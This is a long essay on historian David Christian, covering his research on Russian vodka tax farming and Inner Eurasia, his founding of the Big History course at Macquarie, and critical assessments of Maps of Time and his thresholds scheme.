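# David Christian: from Russian historian to founder of Big History

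## Training and work as a historian of Russia

David Christian (born 1946) is a historian of Russia who became known for big history, the study of the past on every time scale, from the origin of the universe to the present. He began teaching a university course on it in 1989, named the approach, and later worked with Bill Gates to bring it into schools.

### Education and influences

Christian was born in Brooklyn, New York. His mother was American and his father British, and he lived in Nigeria until he was seven, when he went to boarding school in England, according to the New York Times' *So Bill Gates Has This Idea for a History Class* (2014). He finished his schooling at Atlantic College, an international sixth-form college in Wales. In a podcast interview, *A Short Story of Everything*, he traced his cynicism about nationalism to this childhood on several continents.

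According to his Macquarie University profile, Christian took a BA in modern history at Oxford (1968), wrote a master's thesis at the University of Western Ontario on Lenin's childhood and youth (1970), and returned to Oxford for a doctorate (1974). His doctoral thesis was on the 1801–1803 reform of the Russian Senate, the empire's highest court and supervisory body. He later turned to peasants, food and drink, the subjects of his first books. In 1975 he started teaching Russian and European history at Macquarie, in Sydney, where he stayed until 2001.

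Christian names two influences on how he thinks about history. One is E. H. Carr, the British historian of the Soviet Union, who took seriously the Marxist view that history is a branch of science. Christian met this idea as a graduate student, and he later adapted the title of Carr's 1961 Cambridge lectures, *What is History?*, for his own essay, *What is Big History?* (2017). He places Carr between two older positions. In the 1890s Lord Acton, who presided over the first *Cambridge Modern History*, believed that historians now had the means to solve every problem about the past. By 1957 George Clark, introducing the second edition, reported that some scholars had given up on objective historical truth. Carr agreed with Clark that historians construct their accounts, and do so differently as their own world changes. But he still thought an account could be a good or a bad guide to what happened,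 and that a good one helps people understand the present. Christian thinks Carr's view of the past covered a wide area but didn't go back far enough, since Carr wanted more attention to Russia and China but showed little interest in prehistory.

Christian found depth in the Annales school, a group of French historians who insisted on studying the past on several scales of time and space. Its best-known member, Fernand Braudel, wrote of the *longue durée*, the slow changes in geography and habit that underlie the events most histories describe. In *Afroeurasia in Geological Time* (2008), Christian compares the choice of scale to a photographer's choice of lens. A close-up and a distant view show different things, so a historian has to choose the scale deliberately.

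Christian gave these accounts long afterwards, when he was already explaining big history, so hindsight may have influenced them somewhat. His Russian books do support what he says about the Annales school, since they are about what ordinary people ate and drank over long periods.

### Food, drink and the vodka tax

The first of them was *Bread and Salt* (1984), a social and economic history of food and drink in Russia that he wrote with R. E. F. Smith. Christian contributed three of its nine chapters. The book describes a peasant diet so plain that even dairy products served mostly as seasoning. Its account of the nineteenth century is gloomy. Taxation forced peasants into the market, severe famines struck towards the century's end, and modernisation did not improve what many peasants ate and drank. The historian Catriona Kelly still includes the book in a reading list of general histories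 of Russian food, beside works published in 2021 and 2022.

Christian then studied drink as a subject in its own right. His book *Living Water: Vodka and Russian Society on the Eve of Emancipation* (1990) covered the decades before the state freed the serfs in 1861, and in it he asked where the money from vodka went. He had already answered much of that question in an article, *Vodka and Corruption in Russia on the Eve of Emancipation* (1987). In the 1850s the vodka trade turned over at least 200 million rubles a year, more than a fifth of the value of all Russia's internal trade.

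The state collected its share through tax farming, selling private businessmen the right to collect a tax. *The Real Problem with Putin's Russia*, a History News Network article by Mark Schrad, who also wrote *Vodka Politics*, describes how this worked. Every four years the treasury held an auction for each district, and the highest bidder won the sole right to run the liquor trade there. The winner took a set quota of vodka from the government's warehouses, supplied the taverns at a price fixed by the government, and paid the treasury the rent he had bid. The state needed no large tax bureaucracy, and because the auction had settled the rent in advance, the money came in every month whether trade was good or bad.

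The fixed price left the tax farmer only a thin legal margin, and the treasury eventually demanded that as well. He therefore made his profit illegally, by watering the vodka, serving short measures or charging above the official price, and he bribed officials to ignore it. The governor of Penza province, A. A. Panchulidze, took 24,000 rubles a year from the local tax farmer, three times his salary. He lost his post after Alexander Herzen's émigré newspaper *Kolokol* exposed him in 1858 and an inquiry followed. In 1850 Nicholas I discovered that nobody in St Petersburg was selling vodka at the legal price and ordered an investigation. The tax farmers told the finance minister that obeying the law would endanger their payments to the treasury, and Nicholas withdrew the order ten days after giving it.

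In his 1987 article, Christian leaves open whether the rules forced tax farmers to cheat. Once a tax farmer had sold his basic quota, he could get extra vodka for about a ruble, and some contemporaries thought he could have sold plenty of good vodka at three rubles and still made money. If they were right, Christian notes, tax farmers kept prices high by commercial choice.

Once a tax farmer had sold his basic quota of vodka, he could get more for about a ruble. Some contemporaries thought he could have sold plenty of good vodka at three rubles and still made money. If they were right, Christian notes, high prices were a commercial choice.

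Others besides the tax farmers also gained from vodka. *Living Water* has chapters on the tavernkeepers, the government and the nobles who distilled it. The publisher's summary, which the bookseller Akademika reproduces, describes a trade that moved wealth upwards through Russian society for centuries.

Christian has given different figures for how much the government earned from vodka. He told the New York Times that vodka brought in an average of 40 percent of Russia's revenues in the nineteenth century, and that the state could not have paid for its army without it. His 1987 article gives an average of 32 percent of ordinary revenues between 1805 and 1862. Vodka's share did pass 40 percent in 1859, when the government took in more than 120 million rubles, but the article calls that year's figures unusual. The summary of *Living Water* puts the share at one-third. In the interview, then,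 Christian presented a peak figure as the average. His remark about the army is better supported, since the radical writer Nikolai Ogarev observed at the time that a sum like that of 1859 would cover most of the army's peacetime expenses.

Journalists attacked the tax farmers in the late 1850s, and in 1859 peasants began refusing to buy vodka. Alan Kimball, in *The Village Kabak as an Expression of Russian Civil Society*, traces this temperance movement to anger at rising prices. In the town of Balashov, in Saratov province, its supporters celebrated their pledge in the church, posted patrols at the tavern doors and fined or detained people who insisted on going in. Elsewhere protesters smashed taverns. In 1863 the government replaced the tax farm with an excise, a duty on the alcohol itself. Kimball reports that the number of taverns then grew dramatically, and Stepanov (2022), in *The Issues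 of Alcohol Production and Abuse in Russia*, describes how the conservative editor Mikhail Katkov campaigned for changes to the excise to curb heavy drinking.

Christian ranks the abolition of the tax farm among the most important of the Great Reforms, the 1860s programme that included the end of serfdom. Reviewers welcomed the book. S. A. Smith called the subject "scandalously neglected", and Geoffrey Giles looked forward to more probing work in the Soviet archives, which were then opening to Western scholars. Giles's hope was reasonable, because Christian's 1987 article relied chiefly on the journalism of the late 1850s and on five volumes from the government commission that recommended the abolition. Both sources are rich, but both were likely to show the tax farmers unfavourably.

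In 1997 he published a textbook, *Imperial and Soviet Russia: Power, Privilege and the Challenge of Modernity*. By then his research had moved well beyond Russia's borders.

### Inner Eurasia

World history studies the human world as a whole, while older courses studied one nation or civilisation. In American schools it gradually replaced "Western Civ", a survey of Europe from about the rise of Rome. William McNeill, a historian at the University of Chicago, had argued that such surveys ignored how much cultures had influenced one another. Historians who no longer treat the nation as the natural unit have to say what should replace it, and Christian proposed a unit for the middle of Eurasia in *Inner Eurasia as a Unit of World History* (1994).

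Inner Eurasia is Christian's name for the inland region of Russia, Central Asia and Mongolia. Kolb (1999), in a review for the network H-Asia, specifies that it covers most of the former Soviet Union, Mongolia, Xinjiang and northern Afghanistan, but not the Caucasus or Tibet. Outer Eurasia surrounds it and consists of the better-watered farming lands from Europe through the Middle East and India to China. Christian treats the interior as one region because its peoples faced ecological and military problems that their neighbours did not, and developed distinctive ways of life in response.

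He developed the idea in the first volume of *A History of Russia, Central Asia and Mongolia* (1998), which took him seven years and covers the period from 100,000 years ago to 1260. He begins with climate, arguing that farming spread slowly because Inner Eurasia is northern, dry and far from the sea. Early farmers settled only a few favourable places, and from about 4000 BCE herding shaped life on the steppe instead. Herders were mobile, skilled in war and quick to assemble an army, but farmers and townspeople held most of the wealth that could sustain an empire. Steppe rulers therefore needed trade or tribute from outside.

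Christian calls the frontier between the two Eurasias the "dynamo" of the region's history. Donald Ostrowski, who reviewed the volume in *Speculum* (2000), highlights his use of two strategies that Thomas Barfield had identified in steppe rulers' dealings with China. A ruler could threaten destructive raids until China paid tribute or kept trade open, or he could defend China's border against other herders in return for Chinese support. For millennia neither herders nor farmers could win a decisive advantage across the ecological divide, and the frontier stayed unstable.

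Thomas Allsen explains in the *Journal of Asian Studies* that Christian sees the ninth-century emergence of Rus', the early state centred on Kiev, as the start of political organisation in the forest zone. In the long run, this brought the military power of settled peoples to the whole northern edge of the steppe for the first time.

Specialists largely accepted the central claim. Allsen found the case for Inner Eurasia as a meaningful unit compelling, and mainly complained that the nomads' political ideology deserved more prominence. Ostrowski called the book a "monumental achievement" of synthesis, but wanted more natural history and better maps. Some of the historical maps showed reservoirs that Soviet dams created in the twentieth century. Kolb praised the scholarship and noted a few omissions and slips.

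The reviewer for *The Medieval Review* was more critical, seeing "geographical and ecological determinism" in the book. The reviewer also detected the influence of Halford Mackinder, the British geographer who called the same area the "Heartland", although Christian had said he was avoiding geopolitical models. The charge of determinism has some force because much of the argument rests on climate, but it does not fit Christian's treatment of the Mongols. He considered the possible explanations for their empire and concluded that it was "a contingent event", dependent on the talents of Chinggis Khan.

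The same reviewer's objections on early medieval history are harder to answer. Christian left the Bulgars out of his account of the western steppe empires, although they were a dominant power in south-eastern Europe in the ninth century. He also described an early Rus' state, or kaghanate, that lasted at least 80 years and copied Khazar institutions. According to the reviewer, the evidence shows only that the Rus' used the title "kaghan" in the 830s. Christian also made plain errors, such as crediting St Cyril with the Cyrillic alphabet when he had devised the Glagolitic. Such mistakes are predictable when one person covers so much ground, and they do not undermine the larger argument about herders and farmers.

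Christian applied that argument to the Silk Roads in *Silk Roads or Steppe Roads?* (2000). Historians had usually treated them as links between the great farming civilisations. Christian argued that exchanges between ecological zones, which joined farmers to the herders of the steppe and the peoples of the northern woodlands, had been just as important.

The second volume of the history, *Inner Eurasia from the Mongol Empire to Today* (2018), appeared twenty years after the first and covers the period up to 2000, during which farming spread through the region and supported new states, including Russia. According to the publisher's description on LibraryThing, the organising idea is "mobilization", or how elites drew resources from their populations and how the region's ecology shaped their methods. The vodka tax farm looks like a good example. For the twentieth century Christian adds fossil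 fuels, whose abundant energy helped to shape the Communist world.

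## The first Big History course and the case for it, 1989–2000

In the late 1980s, while Christian was still researching vodka, the historians at Macquarie were discussing what to teach their first-year students. Christian (2009), in *Big History*, recalls suggesting as a joke that they teach "the whole of history". His colleagues ignored the remark. The idea sounds more serious in his talk *What's the Use of "Big History?"* (2005), given to American history teachers, where he asks why history shouldn't start its introductory courses at the beginning, as other disciplines do. The historian Marnie Hughes-Warrington (2005), in *Big History*, dates the meeting to 1988, while Christian's talk implies about 1987.

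Whether or not it was a joke, it left him wondering when history began. His colleagues had no serious answer either, and he found it embarrassing that a professional historian did not know the outer limits of the subject. He first thought of starting with *Homo sapiens*, which already meant covering prehistory and biology. But human origins led him back to upright walking, mammals and intelligence, then to the origin of life, and finally to the planet and universe that life depended on. He stopped at the Big Bang because nobody has evidence about anything that happened before a tiny fraction of a second after it.

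### The Macquarie course

Christian began teaching the course in 1989 under the title "An Introduction to World History". It ran for thirteen weeks, with two lectures and a tutorial each week, and he liked to appal other historians by telling them it covered a billion years a week. He recruited lecturers from astronomy, geology, biology, palaeontology, anthropology, prehistory, and classical and modern history.

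Christian set out the syllabus in *The Case for "Big History"* (1991), an article for the *Journal of World History*. After introductory lectures on time and on creation myths, an astronomer gave two lectures on the origins of the universe, galaxies and stars. Lectures on the solar system, the earth and its atmosphere, and the evolution of life came next. The course reached human beings in the fifth week, agriculture and the first class structures some weeks later, and the early civilisations, where historians usually begin, only in the ninth. Humans still took up nine of the thirteen weeks, although on Christian's figures our species has existed for less than 0.002 percent of the universe's history.

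Between the scientists' lectures and the historians', Christian put one on whether history is less scientific than science. The answer was a cautious no. Students had to consider, for example, whether a written document is fundamentally different as evidence from the light of a distant galaxy, whose shift towards red shows that the galaxy is moving away.

Christian gave the final lecture with a biologist. They looked for a pattern in the history of humanity, the planet and the universe, and found two themes. One was entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down, and the other was the creative forces that build complex things and sustain them for a time. In their account, stars, living things and societies all keep a precarious balance, pass through crises, find a new balance and eventually fail. They saw the last few thousand years as a burst of turbulence after a long human equilibrium,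 and ended by asking whether humanity would find a new equilibrium. The comparison between stars and societies is loose, because known physics explains why a star runs out of fuel, but nobody has shown that societies must fail in a comparable way. Hughes-Warrington notes that Christian later dropped the idea of "equilibrium systems", though he remained interested in how order and disorder interact.

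Christian was nervous about the opening weeks. David Allen of the Anglo-Australian Observatory, who was to lecture on the Big Bang, phoned to apologise that he had been too busy to prepare much. Allen arrived without notes or slides. Christian offered him coffee, hoping he would jot something down, but Allen asked for a tour of the campus instead. He then spoke in a quiet, undramatic voice to more than 200 people, who listened in silence. Christian said he first believed the course might work during that lecture.

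The course became the largest in the modern history department, which made Christian "invulnerable" there. Every year some students found it exhilarating, but others did not. One complained about the "boring stuff" on the universe and wanted to study only the First World War. These are a teacher's recollections, and high enrolment shows that students were curious but not how much they learned.

Christian told David Myton in an interview for Campus Morning Mail that the early course was "kind of chaotic". Each discipline had its own vocabulary and its own idea of a good argument, and the lecturers had to learn to translate. Christian gradually gave more of the lectures himself, which made the course "more coherent, if less expert". By the mid-1990s he had a connected narrative.

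### Choosing a scale

Christian's 1991 article started from a complaint that world historians already shared. Since Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century German who made archival research the model for the profession, historians had collected a vast amount of detail but neglected the larger picture, so they found it increasingly hard to explain to students why history was worth studying. World historians had responded by studying larger areas, and Christian proposed studying longer periods as well.

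He gave two reasons, which support slightly different conclusions. The first is that nobody can fully understand the last few thousand years without understanding the far longer age of hunting and gathering, or that age without understanding human evolution, and so on back to the Big Bang. The second is that the right time scale depends on the question. A historian who asks how humans have affected their environment needs to look at millions of years, and one who asks about the significance of life in the universe needs to look at billions.

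The argument from context is weaker than it seems, because each wider context usually adds less than the one before. A historian of the vodka tax learns a good deal from knowing about serfdom, but almost nothing from knowing how stars form. The argument from questions is sounder, but it justifies the history of the universe only as one useful scale among many. Christian seems to have accepted this, since he ended the article by denying that he was attacking "small history" and said his real complaint was against historians who define their task almost entirely as detailed research.

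He expected critics to object that history on this scale would lose all detail and become empty, or that it would involve too much information for anyone to handle. He answered both objections with the comparison to a photographer's lens that he used again in 2008, arguing that detail is relative and that larger objects come into view as small ones disappear. This answers the charge of emptiness, but it gives historians no way to choose which large objects to include. Geologists can organise their material around plate tectonics, and biologists around natural selection. Historians have no such shared theory, as Fred Spier, who teaches big history in Amsterdam, points out in *Big History* (2008). Selection is therefore hardest in the human part of the story, where Christian's expertise lay.

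A third objection was that no one can be expert in everything. Christian agreed, but thought the difficulty "purely practical". Universities already divide work among specialists, and historians could borrow from colleagues and from the many good popular books that scientists had begun to write. Teaching the course showed the limits of this answer, because someone still had to connect the specialists' contributions, and that meant teaching outside their own field. Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist who taught a similar course at Harvard, describes in his essay *Cosmic Evolution* how he first invited guest speakers, including the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and E. O. Wilson. Their talks were fine individually but did not connect, so he took a year's leave to learn the science and then taught the course alone. Christian moved in the same direction at Macquarie.

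Christian has since defended the risk. In Times Higher Education's profile *David Christian* (2018), he distinguished getting facts wrong, which he would not excuse, from occasionally getting nuances wrong, which he called "a risk worth taking". This is reasonable for an introductory course, especially with specialists at hand to correct the lecturer. It is harder to defend in research, because a historian who depends on popular summaries can't easily judge between specialists who disagree.

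He also thought that historians would gain new methods by crossing these boundaries, and he took the origins of farming as his example. In a 1984 book, David Rindos had explained farming as coevolution, in which two species adapt to each other. Several kinds of ant "farm" plants in this sense. Hunter-gatherers scattered the seeds of the plants they liked best around their regular camps, so these plants flourished there, and people in turn changed their habits to make use of them. The plants changed genetically and the humans culturally, without anyone planning to invent agriculture. Christian used the theory, without vouching for it, to show that biologists could explain such a change without relying on human intentions, an approach historians might not have considered.

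### Growth as the exception

The article's main example is economic growth. The economic historian E. L. Jones had suggested that a "propensity for growth" was widespread in human societies, since most people want to escape poverty, and had found evidence of growth over the past 5,000 years. Christian replied that a claim about the human species should be examined over the whole time the species has existed. He put the species' age at about 250,000 years, a compromise between estimates ranging from 50,000 to 400,000, and used population to measure growth. The growth rates and doubling times below are calculated from his figures.

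| Period | World population | Average growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250,000 years before farming | 2 million to 10 million | 0.0006% | over 100,000 years |
| 10,000 to 2,000 years ago | 10 million to 200 million | 0.04% | about 1,900 years |
| Last 2,000 years | 200 million to 5 billion | 0.16% | about 430 years |

Population growth averaged about 0.06 percent a year over the last 10,000 years, roughly a hundred times as fast as before. That period makes up 4 percent of the species' history, and the most spectacular growth came in the last 0.2 percent, or about 500 years. Christian concluded that growth is an aberration in human history. He wrote of the need to explain why one large mammal had suddenly begun to multiply like a plague species.

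His early population figures are guesses, but the contrast does not depend on them. If there had been only a million people at the start, growth before farming would still have been more than sixty times slower than after it. If the species were only 50,000 years old, the farming era would still make up just a fifth of its history.

The weaker step in the argument is the one from population to productivity, which Christian himself qualified. Population can rise without anyone producing more, because people move into empty land. Population figures can also hide changes in how much each person produces. Christian's 2005 talk allows a rough check because it included figures for daily energy use per person. Hunter-gatherers used about 5,000 Calories a day, early farmers 12,000, advanced farming societies 26,000, early industrial societies 77,000 and modern industrial ones 230,000. Energy use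 per person has risen 46-fold since the Palaeolithic, while population rose 500-fold on his 1991 figures, so population growth greatly overstates the rise in energy use per person.

The energy figures still support his main point, because most of the increase came with industry. But energy is only a rough guide to productivity, and a single figure for the whole Palaeolithic can't show whether anything changed during it. Population is therefore the only evidence for the claim that productivity did not change in the long period before farming.

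The example does not refute Jones either. He was writing about what people want, while Christian's figures show what happened. If people used every improvement to feed more children, they could have wanted to be richer for thousands of years without becoming so. An average over 250,000 years also hides local booms and collapses, and Christian acknowledged such fluctuations. He did establish that sustained growth is rare and recent, and that a historian who studies only the last few centuries could easily think it normal. He made that point again in his 2017 essay, warning that most historians study only the last 500 years.

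### A modern creation myth

Christian's most ambitious claim was that history could do for modern societies what creation myths had done for earlier ones. Creation myths answer questions about where the heavens, the earth, living things and people came from. He thought history could matter as much, but only if historians asked equally large questions. He also thought teachers would not need to explain why such a subject was important, though the student who preferred the First World War suggests that some would.

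Hughes-Warrington observes that the word "myth" was bound to trouble historians, because they commonly use it for mistaken or primitive beliefs. Christian was comparing the purpose of the stories rather than their truth, and he had his lecturers discuss the evidence for each theory they taught. He later preferred the phrase "origin story" and told Myton that Big History's origin story is open to constant testing and revision.

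A more serious objection came from postmodern critics, who distrusted any single story of the past. In their view, a smooth narrative conceals accidents and breaks, and helps those who tell it to keep their power. Christian replied that large stories will circulate whether or not academics tell them, so scholars who refuse only lose their influence. He also used the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term *anomie*, the sense of not fitting in, to describe what people suffer without such a story. Hughes-Warrington responds that many postmodernists would regard "fitting in" as the problem.

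In his replies, Christian makes a good case that people need some account of their origins, but he doesn't show that one account should serve everybody. Scientists can settle the age of the earth for people of every culture, but they can't settle which civilisations the course should cover.

### The future

Historians have traditionally avoided discussing the future. Christian thought this made sense only while they studied short periods, because long trends offer some hints about what comes next. He again used the example of growth, which can't continue for ever because it would soon lead to impossible levels of population and consumption. Historians can therefore be certain that the trend will change, and can ask whether famine, climate, ecological damage or deliberate human choice will change it.

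This argument is valid, but it shows only that growth must stop. It doesn't show when, or whether the end will be gradual or catastrophic.

Christian recalls that students pushed the course further in this direction because they were shocked that teachers who dealt in such large trends would not discuss the near future. For several years he and the biology lecturer David Briscoe gave a double lecture in which one argued that the future would be bleak and the other that it would be utopian. Long trends alone were not enough to decide between the two. The course eventually offered projections on every scale, up to the future of the universe.

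### Who came first

Others had taught the history of everything from the Big Bang onwards before Christian did. Chaisson and the astronomer George Field started their Harvard course, "Cosmic Evolution", in the mid-1970s, and within three years it was the largest science course on campus. Before them, the astronomer Harlow Shapley had taught a broad survey at Harvard from the 1920s to the 1950s. In 2011, Chaisson was irritated to find that Wikipedia gave the impression that historians had invented the subject about twenty years earlier.

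In the 1990s Christian and Spier both believed they were designing something entirely new, but Spier later found that they had predecessors. Alexander von Humboldt had tried to describe the whole physical world in *Kosmos* (1845–59), and the Scottish publisher Robert Chambers had written an anonymous natural history of creation in 1844. Around 1980 several American scientists besides Chaisson were also writing or teaching histories of the universe.

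Christian places big history in the tradition of universal history, the attempt to write one connected history of everything known. Historians abandoned it in the late nineteenth century, when they decided that reliable history required written documents. Scientists removed that obstacle in the mid-twentieth century by learning to date things that nobody had written about. Half of the radioactive carbon in a piece of wood or bone decays in about 5,730 years, so the amount left indicates its age, up to about 50,000 years. Uranium decays far more slowly, and in 1953 Clair Patterson used meteorites to date the earth to about 4.5 billion years ago. Once such dates existed, several people began to assemble them into a single story.

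Among historians, Christian's closest rival is John Mears of Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Christian says that Mears began a similar course at about the same time as his own. In *On Becoming a Big Historian*, Mears (2013) writes that he decided to develop his survey in the early 1990s, which would put Christian's course first. Mears had worked out much of the idea earlier, in a 1979 proposal for four linked university courses that would run from the formation of the elements to the modern world. He published the proposal in 1986. When the International Big History Association's *Origins* (2015) reprinted it, Mears explained that he had been thinking about general education and had not yet imagined big history as a field.

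Christian's course also led directly to others. The Dutch sociologist Johan Goudsblom came across it while visiting Macquarie in 1992, and back in Amsterdam he asked Spier to help him set up another. According to Spier's *The Small History of the Big History Course*, it opened in 1994 to a full hall of 200 students, and in 1996 William McNeill gave it half the money from his Erasmus Prize. While planning the lectures, Spier realised that he was also working out a structure for the whole past, which he set out in *The Structure of Big History* (1996). Christian calls it the first book on the subject, but Spier credits Erich Jantsch's *The Self-Organizing Universe* (1980) with the first general scheme.

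Christian chose the name "Big History" because he wanted a short, memorable label for his course. Macquarie's catalogue entry for *The case for 'Big History'* describes the 1991 article as the "first systematic use of the term". He soon had doubts about the name, and in 2005 he apologised for it as "over-blown, strident, and pretentious", but he kept it because it had stuck. Chaisson, who had more reason than most to resent the name, thought it clear and unpretentious.

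## San Diego, Maps of Time and the recorded lectures, 2001–2008

Christian moved to San Diego State University in 2001 and taught big history, world environmental history, Russian history and the history of Inner Eurasia. The move brought him closer to American world historians, who had shown the most interest in his 1991 article. He joined a team led by Ross Dunn that wrote the online syllabus *World History for Us All*, and co-edited the *Berkshire Encyclopedia of World History*.

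In *Macrohistory*, Christian (2005) published a fifteen-week syllabus that kept the Macquarie order. The lecture on history and science had become a full week, and the course now reached human beings in the sixth week. He liked to ask students "where do I live?" and have them answer with maps of the street, city, country and world. Then he asked what the world map of time would look like.

### Maps of Time

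Christian's own answer was *Maps of Time* (2004), a book that goes from the Big Bang to possible futures in fifteen chapters, in much the same order as the course. He had sketched the argument a year earlier in an article, "World History in Context", and the essay *Mapping Time* describes the book as developing that argument in more detail.

*Maps of Time* is still mainly about people. In the second edition (2011), the universe, the earth and life before humans take up 122 pages, about a quarter of the main text, while the modern era alone takes up 132.

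William McNeill, who had already given prize money to the Amsterdam course, wrote the foreword to *Maps of Time*. He compared Christian's achievement to Isaac Newton's in bringing the heavens and the earth under the same laws of motion. The comparison fits Christian's ambition better than his result, because Newton's laws predict how particular bodies will move, while Christian offers nothing similar for societies, which he thinks are too complex for such laws. The World History Association gave the book its prize in 2005, and Spanish and Chinese translations had appeared by 2008.

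### Energy and complexity

Christian used an idea from physics to turn a list of events from the Big Bang to the present into an argument. A random patch of the universe would almost certainly be cold and nearly empty, because simplicity is the normal state. Anything with structure tends to fall apart unless energy keeps flowing through it. Christian compares maintaining order to climbing up a down escalator. Stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen, plants by capturing sunlight, and cities by bringing in food and fuel. If complex things are harder to maintain than simple ones, they should need more energy for their size.

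Eric Chaisson had tried to measure complexity in his 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*. He divided the usable energy flowing through an object each second by the object's mass. Christian reproduced Chaisson's estimates.

| Object | Energy flow (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Galaxy, such as the Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Star, such as the sun | 2 |
| Planet, such as the earth | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
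| Animal, such as a human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Modern human society | 500,000 |

Gram for gram, a human body uses 10,000 times as much energy as the sun, though the sun gives off far more in total because of its mass. Christian concluded that modern societies may be among the most complex things in the universe, and that this could explain why historians have never found laws like those of physics.

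He was careful about the figures, calling them "back-of-the-envelope" calculations that showed a "rough correlation". Even so, they can't rank complexity in the way he wanted. The brain's figure is more than seven times the body's, although the body includes the brain. A kilogram of dry firewood contains about 15 million joules, and if it burns away in an hour it releases roughly 40 million ergs per second per gram, some eighty times the figure for modern society. Energy flow is therefore better understood as something complex things require than as a measure of how complex they are. Without a separate definition of complexity, nobody can check whether complexity and energy flow rise together.

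Christian applied the idea to human history in his 2005 talk to American teachers. He started with the 46-fold rise in energy use per person, from about 5,000 Calories a day to 230,000. He reckoned that population had also grown at least a thousandfold in the last 10,000 years, so total energy use had risen about 46,000 times, or in his words "almost 50,000 times".

The total is too high because the calculation counts everyone alive as using as much energy as people in an industrial society, and most people in 2005 did not. It also depends on the starting population, which his 1991 article put at 10 million. That figure would make the increase by 2005 nearer 650-fold than a thousandfold.

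The total also doesn't measure complexity as Chaisson defines it. He divides energy by mass, and a thousand times as many people have about a thousand times as much mass, so only the 46-fold rise per person is relevant.

The total is more useful as a guide to what humans have done to the planet. Christian cites estimates that people now use or divert 25 to 40 percent of the solar energy that land plants capture, leaving less for other species. About 24 percent of mammal species and 11 percent of bird species were under threat when he wrote. He imagines palaeontologists visiting the earth in a billion years and finding a mass extinction that coincided with the success of humans.

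Christian told the teachers that complexity is "not necessarily good or progressive". Chaisson's original table also included estimates of how long each kind of object lasts, and Christian pointed out that the more complex ones tend to be rarer and shorter-lived.

### Collective learning

Christian relied on collective learning, the human ability to share knowledge and add to it over generations, to explain why one species kept finding more energy to use, which energy flows do not explain.

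Christian distinguished collective learning from two older ways of adapting. Natural selection preserves successful changes in DNA, but it is slow because each change takes a lifetime to test. An animal with a brain can learn much faster, but most of what it learns dies with it. Human language is precise and flexible enough for people to pass on in detail what they have learned, so knowledge accumulates in the community. Christian compared our species with the Neanderthals, who probably had larger brains than ours but died out about 30,000 years ago, while we spread across the world.

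The idea of collective learning gave historians a subject of their own, the one species in which shared knowledge drives change faster than the natural selection that biologists study. It also gave them specific questions, such as how people stored information, how far it travelled and what interrupted it.

On Christian's own account, people have had collective learning for about 200,000 years, but population barely grew until the last 10,000, so language alone can't explain the acceleration. He explained it by the size of the networks through which people exchanged ideas. Farming supported larger populations, cities connected them, and bigger networks led to more inventions, which supported more people.

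He used the same reasoning to explain the rise of Europe. Afro-Eurasia had the largest and oldest network, with Mesopotamia near its centre. After 1500, ships joined it to the Americas, and the Atlantic coast of Europe became the new centre. Christian thought this was the key to modern science and technology, while admitting that "not all historians would agree". The explanation is plausible and at least partly testable, because it predicts that isolated societies innovate more slowly. But a large network is both a cause and a result of growth, so evidence that the two rose together would not show which came first.

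In *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, Spier (2022) also objects that collective learning is essentially the same as "culture" as the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it in 1871, and that big historians should give equal attention to "collective forgetting". Christian had partly conceded the first point in 2009, when he offered "cultural change" as the more familiar label. His innovation was the importance he gave collective learning, as the feature that separates human history from the history of other species. On the second point, he mentions "occasional setbacks" but gives them no comparable place in his theory.

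### The recorded lectures and the eight thresholds

The Teaching Company, an American firm that sells recorded university courses, released 48 lectures by Christian in 2008 as *Big History: The Big Bang, Life on Earth, and the Rise of Humanity*. Bill Gates later watched them.

Christian organised the lectures around eight thresholds, points at which something more complex appeared. Each new thing had "emergent" properties that its parts did not have separately. He thought this was why a different discipline usually studied each one.

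| Threshold | Approximate date | Discipline | Lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The universe | 13.7 billion years ago | Cosmology | 2 |
| 2. The first stars | More than 12 billion years ago | Astronomy | 1 |
| 3. The chemical elements | When early stars died | Chemistry | 1 |
| 4. The earth and solar system | 4.5 billion years ago | Geology | 3 |
| 5. Life | Almost 4 billion years ago | Biology | 8 |
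| 6. Human beings | 200,000–300,000 years ago | Human history | 4 |
| 7. Agriculture | 10,000–11,000 years ago | Human history | 14 |
| 8. The modern world | The last few centuries | Human history | 8 |

The other seven lectures introduce the subject and discuss the future.

Accounts differ on when Christian devised this scheme. OER Project's *An Introduction to Big History* credits *Maps of Time* with the term "thresholds of increasing complexity". Spier, who worked closely with Christian from 1995, writes that the thresholds are not in *Maps of Time* and that Christian introduced them in the lectures. Until 2020, Spier had assumed the lectures were just an audio version of the book.

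Spier's account fits the other evidence better. None of the book's chapter titles includes the word "threshold", though the second chapter is partly about "the beginnings of complexity". In his 2005 talk, Christian still listed six turning points in human history alone. Two of them, the first cities and states and the Columbian exchange (the movement of people, plants, animals and ideas across the Atlantic after 1492), are not among the eight thresholds. The book therefore contained the idea of rising complexity, but the numbered scheme seems to have come later.

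Spier wants big historians to abandon the scheme of eight thresholds. His main complaint is that nobody has said what qualifies as a threshold, and he asks why the control of fire, complex cells and the first states do not count. The thresholds also differ in scale. The first three concern the whole universe, the fourth one solar system, and the last three one species, whose history Spier puts at no more than 0.05 percent of the time since the Big Bang. All eight mark gains in complexity, although complex things also decline and disappear.

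When Spier raised these points privately, Christian and others replied that the choice was indeed arbitrary but worked well in teaching. Christian has said much the same in public. In a conversation for the website Edge, which New Savanna (2015) quotes, he called the eight thresholds "just a convenience". That is a good enough reason to use them in a lecture plan, since students need some way to organise 13.7 billion years, but a poor defence of them as a theory of the past. Christian also changed his list between 2005 and 2008, which supports Spier's view that he had no fixed rule for choosing thresholds.

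### Reviews

The extracts that the publisher reprints from reviews of *Maps of Time* are mostly enthusiastic. The *Guardian*'s reviewer admired the book's synthesis and scholarship, and the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History* praised its clarity and modesty. *The Times* judged it the best work of its kind and "a brilliantly executed act of provocation". Nick Doumanis, in the *Australian Journal of Politics and History*, recommended it to historians "who enjoy an intellectual rush". Christian was delighted, because he himself compared teaching the subject to riding a motorbike fast along a cliff.

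O'Hara (2006) gave the most searching assessment in *Essay-Review of Christian's Maps of Time*. He praised the writing and thought the book deserved a charitable reading, but found mistakes in the biology, including a description of Erasmus Darwin as Charles Darwin's uncle rather than his grandfather. He also doubted that beginners could use the book. It treats the French Revolution as an example of how states grew stronger, without explaining what happened or who took part.

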